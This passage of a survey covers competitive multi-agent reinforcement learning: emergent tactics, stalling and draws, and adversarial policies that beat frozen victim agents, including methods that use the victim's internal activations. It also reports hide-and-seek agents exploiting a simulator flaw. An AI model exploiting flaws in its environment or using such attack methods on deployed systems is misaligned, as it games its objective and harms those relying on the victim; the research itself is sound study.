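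Bansal and colleagues also varied how far back in training the opponents came from. They trained four Sumo agents per body and matched them against one another. With humanoids, training against only the latest opponent gave an average win rate of 25%, compared with 63% for opponents drawn from the most recent half of training and 35% for opponents drawn from the whole of training. With ants, drawing from the whole of training worked best, at 50%, compared with 34% for the latest opponent alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, whereas even a randomly moving ant is a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

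### Tactics and skills

Good balance is useful against any opponent, unlike stepping aside at the edge of the ring, which works against one who charges. Bansal and colleagues tested the balance of a humanoid trained on Sumo by pushing it with simulated wind, which it had never encountered. It stayed up for an average of 372 steps under the weakest force, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. Under the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95 steps.

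Fighting skills transferred less well. After long training, agents did well against their own training partner but poorly against opponents from another run that differed only in its random starting point. Training three policies together, each against all of them, produced clearly better Sumo humanoids but made little difference to the ants. Later researchers used the released agents as victims in experiments on adversarial policies.

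Pasumarti and colleagues saw the same weakness in real drones. One rival, trained with a different reward, flew so badly outside the simulator that it lost to every opponent except the competitively trained drone, with which it drew all three races. The competitively trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, apparently because its training had not included such erratic flying.

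A game whose best play is known helps to tell tactics from skills exactly. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) use such a game, in which an attacker tries to move pieces up a board with K levels. Each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. A piece on level l has a value of 2^−(K−l), which doubles with each level and reaches 1 at the top. The defender's best policy is to destroy the set with the larger total value. If the pieces start with a total value below 1, this policy always wins, because the surviving set has at most half the total, so doubling its value can't bring the total up to 1.

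One defender was trained against an attacker that played perfectly, splitting the pieces as evenly as possible. It did much worse when tested against an attacker that made lopsided splits, where the right choice should be easier to see. A second defender, trained against an attacker that was itself learning, did noticeably better on the same test, although it had never met the test attacker either. The first defender had learned to answer perfect play without learning the general rule. The second probably benefited from practice against the many different mistakes a learning opponent makes.

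### Hide-and-seek

The longest documented sequence of strategies and counter-strategies comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, at every step, each hider receives +1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far loses 10 points. Agents receive no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

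| Games played so far | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" to the shelter |
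| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes and ramps before the seekers can move |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator that lets an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box that it is holding moves with it. Competition led agents to exploit this flaw, just as it had led them to use ramps.

The sequence also depended on the environment and the size of the training batches. All six stages appeared when the walls, starting positions and number of boxes varied. Only four appeared without walls, and only two when each team was also reduced to one agent. Agents trained on much smaller batches of games never learned the ramp defence. A rival makes a counter-strategy worth learning, but agents must still discover it, which is more likely with a varied environment and a lot of practice.

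### FortAttack

Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, obtained a similar sequence on a laptop in a day or two. In their game, FortAttack, five guards defend a fort against five attackers, and every agent can fire a short laser beam that kills opponents. The attackers win if any one of them reaches the fort. The guards win by killing them all or by keeping them out until time runs out. The agents on a team share one network, and their rewards combine individual and team results. Six stages followed:

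1. Agents on both sides move and shoot at random.
2. Attackers head for the fort, and guards fire continuously to create a deadly zone in front of it.
3. Attackers approach from all directions, and one slips in from the side.
4. Guards spread out and shoot attackers before they can slip past.
5. Most attackers advance on the right while one waits on the left. The guards shoot towards the right, and the waiting attacker gets in.
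6. Guards spread more widely and cover both sides.

Throughout, one team's reward rose as the other's fell. Deka and Sycara then trained one guard policy against all their stored attacker strategies, picking one at random for each game. This time the guards' reward rose steadily.

### What observers add to the recordings

The recordings of Deka and Sycara's fifth stage support a modest description, in which one attacker hangs back while the guards fire elsewhere, and this wins often enough for training to reinforce it. Deka and Sycara go further, calling the stage deception and the attackers clever, and Baker and colleagues similarly write that hiders "intentionally" change their surroundings. Deka and Sycara's pictures of the guards' attention (how much weight a guard's network gives each other agent) show one guard concentrating on the advancing attackers until too late. This explains why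 the trick works on the guards, but it doesn't show that the attackers' network represents what the guards will notice.

Researchers could remove the advancing attackers, or fix the guards' aim, to test whether the last attacker waits for the guards to be distracted. If it still waited just as long, its waiting would be a habit and not a response to them. The race against a crashed drone is a test of this kind. If the behaviour did change, that would show only that it depends on the opponent, which is enough to call it a tactic but not to establish an intention to deceive.

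Even a count of tactics depends on how each tactic is defined. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), an attacker creates enemy units that advance down a ten-lane board, and four defenders move sideways and shoot at them. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, health, speed and other properties, and creating stronger units takes more energy. Hill trained both sides for only 500 games, repeated the training 100 times, and calculated the share of games in which four patterns appeared.

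| Pattern and definition | Both sides trained | Both sides random | Trained against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem: a new unit in the same lane as one created a step earlier | 98.2% | 6.7% | 21.2% |
| Flanking: units in the outer two lanes on both sides within two steps | 94.0% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Spreading: all defenders in different lanes for five steps | 92.6% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| Focusing: three or more defenders in one lane for two steps | 81.4% | 0.5% | 9.3% |

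Hill describes the tandem as a sturdy unit shielding a more damaging one behind it, but the definition doesn't specify either unit's strength. The trained games also lasted 83 steps, compared with 19 for random play, so any pattern had more time to occur.

The definitions of tandems and flanking moves are so loose that an attacker creating one unit per step in a random lane would produce about 8.2 tandems and 6.6 flanking moves in 83 steps. Hill's trained attacker averaged 8.0 and 4.9. The attacker loses reward when it tries to create a unit it cannot afford, so it may simply have learned to create cheap units often. The high percentages show that training changed its behaviour, but not that it learned to shield or flank.

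The results for defenders are better evidence that a learning opponent matters. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps on average, much longer than in the main experiment, but still rarely spread out or focused. Long games alone therefore cannot explain why defenders spread out and focus.

### When attacker and defender settle

In some games, the two sides' strategies stop changing. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) models a computer network in which an attacker must break through intermediate machines to reach one that holds data. In each round, the attacker either scans a machine or strengthens one of four types of attack on it, while the defender improves either a machine's protection against one type of attack or its ability to detect attacks. An attack succeeds once its strength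 exceeds the matching defence. If an attack fails, the attacker may be detected, in which case the defender wins.

Hammar and Stadler trained an attacker and a defender together from three starting positions. In the two with strong defences and few weak points, the attacker's win rate settled after about 1,000 rounds of training. In the third, where every machine was weak, it swung more and more widely, even though the agents also trained against a pool of past opponents. Hammar and Stadler attribute the swings to each side adapting too closely to the other's latest policy. The starting position probably matters because a network with few openings limits where the attack can come from. If every route is open, any change in the defence makes another route attractive.

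Agents learned mostly deterministic policies against a fixed opponent, but when the opponent was also learning, they learned to randomise, as one would expect from the Rush and Feint example. However, a steady win rate does not prove that the policies are in equilibrium.

### Arms race or cycle

Researchers often call these sequences arms races, a term from the biologists Dawkins and Krebs. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) explain in *MatrixWorld* that the term requires only that each side keeps adapting to the other, not that either becomes stronger in general. Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes: one side drives the other to extinction, one side reaches its optimum first, the two reach an equilibrium, or they cycle endlessly.

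Reward alone doesn't show whether competing agents are making progress, since it can rise while they cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and stay flat while both sides improve at the same rate. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, therefore distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones as well, and global progress means doing better against opponents the agent has never met.

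One experiment tested for progress in simulated predator and prey robots over 150,000 generations. Each generation kept mutated copies that did at least as well as their parents. In the basic version, every robot competed against all 80 current opponents. The robots kept adapting to the end, but showed no reliable historical or global progress.

In a second version, ten robots evolved against ten chosen opponents for 100 generations. Simione and Nolfi then tested them against all 80 and discarded those that had improved only against the chosen ten. With this filter, the robots made lasting progress. For example, prey from generation 120,000 did better against the final predators than prey from generation 70,000 did. There were only five runs of each version, so the lack of a significant trend in the plain version is weak evidence by itself that it made no lasting progress. But the filtered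 robots also did significantly better against the plain version's robots than against their own contemporaries, which supports the same conclusion.

Beating past opponents is not sufficient either. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against an archive of all previous champions. These robots became better at beating the archive but were less effective than robots evolved without it, apparently because they had specialised in the archived opponents. A convincing test needs opponents from a separate training run, or a new opponent trained to find weaknesses.

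By this standard, the evidence from hide-and-seek is mixed. The final hiders lock the ramps as well as the boxes, so they kept the earlier defence and added a new one, which would not happen in a pure cycle. Baker and colleagues also retrained agents from each stage on five other tasks. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than those from the first on a task that required remembering a starting position. On tasks that involved arranging boxes, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as the later ones.

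## Stalling, avoidance and playing for a draw

Stalling means delaying, retreating or repeating moves to avoid a decisive result until time runs out or the rules declare a draw. Competition can produce stalling just as it produces blocks and feints. A recording of an agent that keeps retreating does not show whether it has learned the game well or badly.

Stalling may be correct under the rules, as it is for a defender who wins when time runs out. It may pay only because the training reward differs from the official result, as when safety penalties teach racing agents to pull off the road. Or the agent may never have learned to attack, although attacking would have earned it more reward. One way to find the cause is to take positions in which the agent stalls, let a second policy attack from the same positions against the same opponent, and compare the two policies on both scores:

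| Cause of the stalling | By the official result | By the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the rules | Stalling does at least as well | Stalling does at least as well |
| Created by the reward | Attacking does better | Stalling does at least as well |
| Failed learning | Attacking does better | Attacking does better |

The test needs a competent attacker, which might be a stronger program or an agent trained with extra help. If every available attacker fails, stalling may be correct, or the attackers may be too weak. Whether stalling is correct also depends on the opponent. For example, a simulated sumo wrestler that kneels instead of fighting may be playing to win against one particular rival.

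### When the rules favour waiting

In two of the robot contests that Bansal and colleagues built, You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the defender succeeds if the opponent has not crossed the line or scored by the end, so getting in the way until then is correct play. In Kick and Defend, they gave the goalkeeper bonuses for touching the ball and staying on its feet, which made its defending look more realistic. They also penalized the goalkeeper and ended the game if it left its area.

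A losing player has good reason to seek a draw. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), two language models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, wrote chess programs and revised them after training games. Opus 5 changed its program to value a draw as highly as a lead of 1.2 pawns whenever the program was at least 2.5 pawns behind. In a later test game, the losing program tried to repeat moves and then reached stalemate, which scored half a point instead of nothing.

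Fable 5 made its chess program value draws more as the move limit approached, from 0.6 pawns at the 170th half-move to 9 pawns at the 280th. In one test game against the chess program Stockfish, this rule kept Fable 5's program from losing until Stockfish made a mistake, and Fable 5's program won by checkmate on move 136.

### What a draw is worth

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player can either wait, which guarantees a draw, or attack, which wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Attacking has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it is better than waiting only when p exceeds 0.5.

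A designer can discourage draws by subtracting 0.2 from both players' scores for each one. Attacking is then better than drawing when 2p − 1 > −0.2, or p > 0.4. But the payoffs of a draw now add up to −0.4, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and equilibrium play loses its guarantee. The penalty can also make an agent worse at the original game. An agent with a 45% chance of success now attacks and averages −0.1 under the official scoring, when a draw would have given it 0.

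More generally, a penalty of c for a draw lowers the threshold to (1 − c)/2. In the sumo contest of Bansal and colleagues, each wrestler receives the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, so c is 1 and any chance of winning justifies an attack. Another remedy is to name one side the loser when time runs out, which keeps the game zero-sum but gives the other side a reason to stall.

A long standoff between good players suggests that starting the fight is a disadvantage. If the odds were the same whoever started it, at least one player would have an even chance or better, and would lose nothing on average by attacking.

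When a game cannot end in a draw, the size of the penalty for losing should not affect which strategy is best. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) reports that simulated tennis agents settled into defensive play, and attributes this to a penalty of 1 for losing combined with the greater risk of attacking shots. But if a win gives a reward of W, a loss gives −L, and the agent wins with probability p, the expected reward is p(W + L) − L, which is highest when p is highest, for any penalty L. The defensive agents had high win rates, so they may just have found a good way to beat their simulated opponent. The reward could still explain the defensive play if it included other rewards during the match, or if training discounted later results.

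### How discounting rewards delay

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 1 after 50 steps counts as 0.99^50, or 0.61, at the start of the game. After 200 steps it counts as 0.13. A player who is bound to lose therefore gains by delaying the loss. The winner's reward shrinks by the same amount, so the game is still zero-sum and the winner has an equally strong reason to finish quickly.

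Discounting can even teach an agent to give up a chance of winning. Suppose a player in trouble can either gamble, which gives a one-in-three chance of winning and ends the game at step 50, or retreat, which guarantees a loss at step 200. The gamble is worth 0.61 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.20 and the retreat −0.13, so training favours the retreat, even though the gamble is better by the official result. The discounted reward favours the gamble only if the chance of winning is above 39%.

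A discount factor closer to 1 weakens this effect. Bansal and colleagues used 0.995, which reduces the penalty for a loss after 200 steps to 37% of its full size. A losing wrestler in their sumo contest therefore still benefits from delaying the end, even though a draw carries the same penalty as a defeat.

Removing the discount takes away the loser's reason to delay. But an agent in a winning position then has no reason to hurry either, because it gets the same reward whether it wins now or 150 moves later.

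### DeepNash's repeated threats

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, had trouble with that last step. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, and wins by capturing the opponent's flag or all of the opponent's movable pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the program by self-play without discounting future rewards. A game counted as a draw after 2,000 moves, or after 200 consecutive moves without an attack. DeepNash won 84% of its 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website and rose to third place there.

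DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares, repeatedly threatening a weaker piece. The rules allow this up to a limit, but human opponents found it annoying, and DeepNash drew some games it could have won. By the test above, those draws look like a failure of learning, since a win would have been better under both the official scoring and the win-or-loss part of the training reward.

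Perolat and colleagues did not retrain the program to fix this. They made two changes to how it played its games:

- **A limit on pointless threats.** After three back-and-forth threats, DeepNash may threaten the same piece in the same small area only once more. If that piece retreats again, DeepNash has to do something else unless its policy offers no alternative.
- **Eagerness.** One of the network's inputs is r, the fraction of the 200 moves without an attack that has already passed. The researchers replaced it with 1 − (1 − r)². After 100 quiet moves, r is 0.5 but the network receives 0.75, as if 150 moves had passed.

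The second change alters only the network's clock input, so it can reduce stalling only if the network has already learned in training to attack more readily when a draw is close.

DeepNash's opponents could also profit from stalling. The network gave every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, so an opponent could make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. A player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities.

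### Ataraxos and the rules against stalling

A newer program, Ataraxos, has overtaken DeepNash. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined self-play with a search before each move. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. At a demonstration during the 2025 world championship, it won 38 games and lost 2. Its reinforcement learning used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's.

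Stratego's competitive rules restrict several forms of stalling. A piece may not cross the same boundary between two squares on more than three consecutive turns. With one exception, a player who is chasing an enemy piece may not make a threat that recreates an earlier position from the chase. The website that hosted the Niemeijer match also declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle. Sokota and colleagues built the rules against chasing into their simulator, so Ataraxos learned under those rules.

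The four draws with Niemeijer do not show that either side was stalling. Niemeijer, the human player, received $100 for a win and $50 for a draw, so the payments gave no reason to prefer a risky attack to a draw unless the attack had at least an even chance of success.

### Pommerman and the fear of bombs

Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Four agents play on an 11 by 11 board, either separately or in two teams. Agents use bombs to clear wooden walls and eliminate opponents. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it and can kill that agent too. A team game is a draw if both sides still have a survivor after 800 steps.

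*Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes never placing bombs as a local optimum (a policy that small changes do not improve) that agents commonly learn. In *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019), an agent trained with deep Q-learning stopped placing bombs and hid in a corner, waiting for the others to eliminate themselves. This strategy failed, and the agent scored −1 in all five reported games.

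Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why bombing is so hard to learn. An untrained agent moves at random, and from a typical starting position it has about a 40% chance of dying from a bomb it has just placed. It might need eight bombs to reach an opponent, and its chance of surviving all eight is 0.6^8, or less than 2%. In one narrow corridor, only one of the 5^9 (nearly two million) possible sequences of moves is safe. The agent therefore learns to associate bombs with losing long before it has a chance to learn that they can help it win.

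Gao and colleagues then trained an agent against opponents that stood still. After 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, it had never succeeded. A second agent learned to win when trained with the same method and a filter that removed moves leading to certain death. The filter made exploration safer without increasing the value of winning, so the first agent failed because of a problem with learning rather than too little incentive to win.

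*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier team agent with a similar filter. The agent won about 70% of its training games against motionless opponents, but fewer than 20% against opponents that moved about safely and never placed bombs. Nearly all the other games against the moving opponents were draws, which gave a reward of 0, and this slowed learning.

But placing few or no bombs can sometimes work. Gao and colleagues found it easy to train an agent that beat Pommerman's standard opponent, SimpleAgent, without placing any bombs. It blocked SimpleAgent diagonally, so that SimpleAgent got stuck beside its own bomb. This tactic did not work against other types of opponent. Caution also helped SimpleAgent. Skynet won about 70% of its games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only about 10% when the researchers changed the SimpleAgents to place a bomb only if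 it guaranteed a kill.

Team rewards can also make agents passive. If one agent eliminates both opponents while its teammate hides, both receive the reward for winning, and Gao and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the hiding. The competition's organisers used a version of the game that discourages hiding by turning the edges of the board into solid walls at set times, killing anyone standing there.

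Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, trained their agent to attack in stages, first against motionless opponents, then against moving ones, and finally against opponents that placed bombs. They also rewarded the agent for exploring, but reduced the weight of this reward as the agent eliminated more opponents. The weight was 1 − tanh(1.2x), where x is the average number of opponents eliminated per game, so it fell from 1 at the start to 0.17 once the agent averaged one elimination per game. When the weight instead fell on a fixed schedule, the agent never got past the second stage, though Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a different schedule might have worked.

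After further training by self-play, the agent beat Skynet in 96% of games. It won only 30% of games against the weakest of six programs that used tree search or communication between teammates, and less than 10% against each of the others.

A reward that depends only on winning does not necessarily make agents passive. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game using only a win-or-loss reward. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

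### Do language models drift into draws?

Researchers also train language models by self-play on text games, hoping to improve their general reasoning. If the two sides draw more and more often, the games provide less to learn from. A draw is still somewhat informative when the predicted result was a win or a loss. But if every available action leads to a draw, the result cannot show which action is better.

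*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its system uses a language model to write new two-player zero-sum games. It rejects a game if fewer than 25% of the matches between two simple score-maximising programs have a winner, and it also applies other tests. The paper compared training on these games with training on three hand-written ones from an earlier system, SPIRAL. The table gives the percentage of draws in the first and last 20 of 200 training steps. The first two columns show results from the same learning method, and the third shows results from a new one that pools information across games.

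| Model | Hand-written games | New games, same method | New games, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 25.0 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 7.4 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 → 30.7 | 4.2 → 15.2 | 4.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.7 → 29.4 | 3.4 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 11.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9 → 30.7 | 3.0 → 12.5 | 2.7 → 11.1 |

The figures support a weaker conclusion than Li and colleagues' claim that a broad collection of games removes the problem. Draws stayed between about 3% and 15% on the new games, but they became more common in seven of the eight runs, usually by a factor of two to four. The proportional increase was roughly the same as on the hand-written games, though from a lower starting point.

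The increase is not necessarily undesirable stalling. One of the hand-written games is tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw if both sides play well. In another, the players negotiate trades, and the one whose holdings gain more value wins. A player should refuse any trade that helps the opponent more than it helps them, and if nobody trades, the game is a draw.

The lower draw rates on the new games may come partly from selecting games that usually produce a winner. They may also result from less practice, since the same training budget covers hundreds of game variants and the model plays each one only a few times. Longer training on the new games would show whether their draw rates level off or continue to rise.

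## Adversarial policies that turn a victim's reactions against it

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular fixed opponent, called the victim, using only legal actions in the game. The agent running the policy is called the adversary. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how vulnerable a well-trained victim can be, using simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and released. One of these robots usually lost to an adversary that never stood up.

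### What counts as an adversarial policy

Most earlier attacks on trained agents altered the agent's input, adding a little noise to the image it received so that its network chose a bad action. An attacker can rarely do this in practice. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot edit individual pixels or make a building disappear. An adversary likewise can influence what the victim observes only by acting in the environment they share.

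An adversary also doesn't need to be a strong player in general, because it only has to beat one opponent. Researchers use "adversarial" in different ways, and *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) lists three meanings: effective at making the target fail, hard for an observer to notice, and specific to its target. The paper requires only effectiveness, so a generally strong player also counts as adversarial. Training against a single victim makes a target-specific attack likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the easiest way to beat the victim may be to play the game well.

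Training an adversarial policy usually produces only an approximate best response to the victim, so the policy's win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. The policy reveals a weakness only if it earns more than the game value.

The definition works best in zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the victim's score by not doing its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game, where the adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero. A variant that keeps the adversary's play rational revealed a more informative weakness in the cooking game Overcooked, where the victim played as if the two cooks would always move around each other clockwise.

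### Freezing the victim

Gleave and colleagues assume that the attacker can play against the victim any number of times and observe its actions, but cannot access the victim network's weights or activations. They also assume that the victim has stopped learning. This second assumption is realistic for safety-critical systems, whose developers usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

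Freezing the victim reduces the game to a Markov decision process for the adversary, as in any search for a best response. If a is the adversary's action, b the victim's action and π_v the victim's policy, the transition function and reward of that process are:

P_v(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_v(s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) r(s, a, b)

The adversary then maximises the expected value of Σ_t γ^t r_v(s_t, a_t), like any single agent. In the Rush and Feint table, if the defender is frozen and holds 90% of the time, Rush wins with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and Feint with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The attacker doesn't have to consider how the defender will respond, so it picks Rush and wins more than the game value of 0.467.

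An attacker facing a robot knows neither π_v nor the physics, so it cannot calculate these sums. It can instead use reinforcement learning, which works from samples the attacker collects by playing against the victim.

The formula assumes that the victim reacts only to the current state. In three of the four contests that Gleave and colleagues studied, the victims' networks had memory. The reduction still holds if the state includes the contents of that memory, but the adversary then has to learn without observing that part of the state.

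The reduction fails if the victim changes its policy. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of an adversary trained against a player who always chooses rock. The adversary soon learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked the released policies for You Shall Not Pass, Kick and Defend, and Sumo, which has humanoid and ant versions. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and scored the best one over 1,000 games.

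In You Shall Not Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker trained alongside the runner. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

These figures put a lower bound on the exploitability of the two original policies. The runner's worst-case opponent wins at least 86% of games against it. The normal blocker's worst-case opponent wins at least 53%, since the original runner already does. The two policies' worst-case win rates therefore fall short of their equilibrium values by a total of at least 0.86 + 0.53 − 1 = 0.39, whereas at an equilibrium the total would be 0. Hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had not removed this weakness, and it did not show in the runner's results against its usual opponent.

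In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did.

The sumo results also depend on a change in the rules. In the original contest, the game is a draw if a wrestler falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues awarded the win to whoever was still standing, so an adversary could win without any contact. When Bui and colleagues repeated the attack in a version where a victim could get a draw by falling untouched, the adversary won 22% of games and drew another 39%, still better than the normal opponent, which won 7% and drew none. Under the original rule, the attack would have looked much less successful,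 though it would have disrupted the victim just as much.

Later researchers got smaller effects in You Shall Not Pass as well. With the same method, Bui and colleagues measured a win rate of 56%, compared with 38% for the normal blocker, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported 51%. A tougher victim is unlikely to explain the difference, because only one runner was ever released for this contest. Picking the best of five adversaries probably explains some of it, since a single training run may find only part of the victim's weakness.

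The method did poorly against victims with ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adversary with more joints controls more of the victim's input and so has more ways to disrupt the victim's behavior. The positions of an opponent's joints take up 24 numbers in the humanoid victim's input and 15 in the ant's. But the comparison involves only two bodies, which also differ in other ways. An ant has four legs and is harder to topple, so a bad action may do it less harm. Hiding some of the humanoid opponent's joints from the victim would test the idea better.

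### Does the adversary win by confusing the victim?

Gleave and colleagues argue that an adversary wins because its particular movements lead the victim to play poorly, rather than because it obstructs the victim or because any strange behaviour disrupts the victim. They offer three kinds of evidence.

They first tested what happens when the victim cannot see the adversary. They fixed the part of the runner's input that describes the blocker's position at a typical starting value and changed nothing else. The table shows how often the blocker won.

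| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Sight helps the runner against a normal blocker. Against the adversary, the runner almost always loses if it can see and almost always wins if it cannot. A physical obstacle would be just as effective against a blind runner, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner observes. Neither the sighted nor the blind runner does better against both blockers. The sighted runner's losses also depart clearly from ideal reasoning, because an agent that weighed evidence perfectly would never do worse on average for having more of it.

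Bui and colleagues ran the opposite test by blinding the blocker. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, since it cannot intercept a runner it cannot see. The adversary trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues fell only from 56% to 48%. Most of its success therefore came from a routine that hardly depends on where the runner is, which is further evidence that it wasn't blocking skilfully. (Their results for Kick and Defend are exactly the same with and without blinding for all five opponents, which would be a remarkable coincidence over 1,000 games and may be a copying error.)

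The second kind of evidence comes from untrained opponents that behave strangely. Gleave and colleagues tried one robot that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. In You Shall Not Pass, both won less than 1% of games, so a collapsed or flailing body is not enough to make the runner fall. In Sumo they also won less than 1%, but this is weak evidence about the humanoid victims, because a humanoid that goes limp falls over and loses whatever its opponent does.

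In Kick and Defend, this control undermines the argument. The random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of games, so the kicker often failed even without facing an adversarial policy. When Bui and colleagues repeated the original attack in this game, the adversary won 48% of the time, compared with 28% for their normal goalkeeper, but a motionless goalkeeper might have done just as well.

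For the third kind of evidence, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations from the victim's network at each of 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by one normal opponent and used it to calculate how likely the activations produced by the other opponents were. The adversary produced the least likely activations. Random play produced activations almost as unlikely, yet it hardly ever won in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid Sumo, two normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random play. Unusual activations may help the adversary win, but they can't be the whole explanation, since victims often cope with them.

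The argument is therefore strongest for You Shall Not Pass, where it rests on both the blinded runner and the motionless blocker. Even there, "confusing" could mean that the runner's network produces meaningless actions when it receives an input unlike any in training. It could also mean that the network produces a reaction, such as a swerve or a brace, that works against a standing blocker but tips the runner over against this one. Both failures would vanish when the runner cannot see the blocker. Comparing the runner's movements just before a fall with its movements against normal blockers would help to tell the two failures apart. The sumo victim that falls while tackling a kneeling opponent looks more like the second case, since it had learned to tackle. So does a result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), where one victim lost the 247 games in which it passed, a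 normal move at the end of a game, and won the three in which it didn't.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this with two copies of the runner. They trained one only against the adversary, and the other against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game.

The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10% against both copies of the runner. The copy trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. The copy with mixed training did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% against the original runner. The researchers suggest this may be because the original runner relied on cues that are useful against normal blockers but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

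Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and attacked again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging, because retraining seems to have closed off attacks that rely on confusion and forced the adversary to make physical contact. They suggest that further rounds of retraining might protect against a wide range of adversaries, but they tested only one. The tripping adversaries also beat the original runner, so that weakness existed before the retraining.

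### Finding weaknesses with more information

In the original method, the adversary learns only from wins and losses. Several later methods give it more information about the victim or more guidance during training.

Casper and colleagues gave adversaries information from inside the victim's network. They trained the adversaries against 20 victims in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. At every step, some adversaries received the victim's estimate of how well it was doing and the probabilities it assigned to its possible actions. Others received the activations of its last layer, or all of these. Adversaries that received the activations did as well after 5 million steps of training as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million, and they kept improving.

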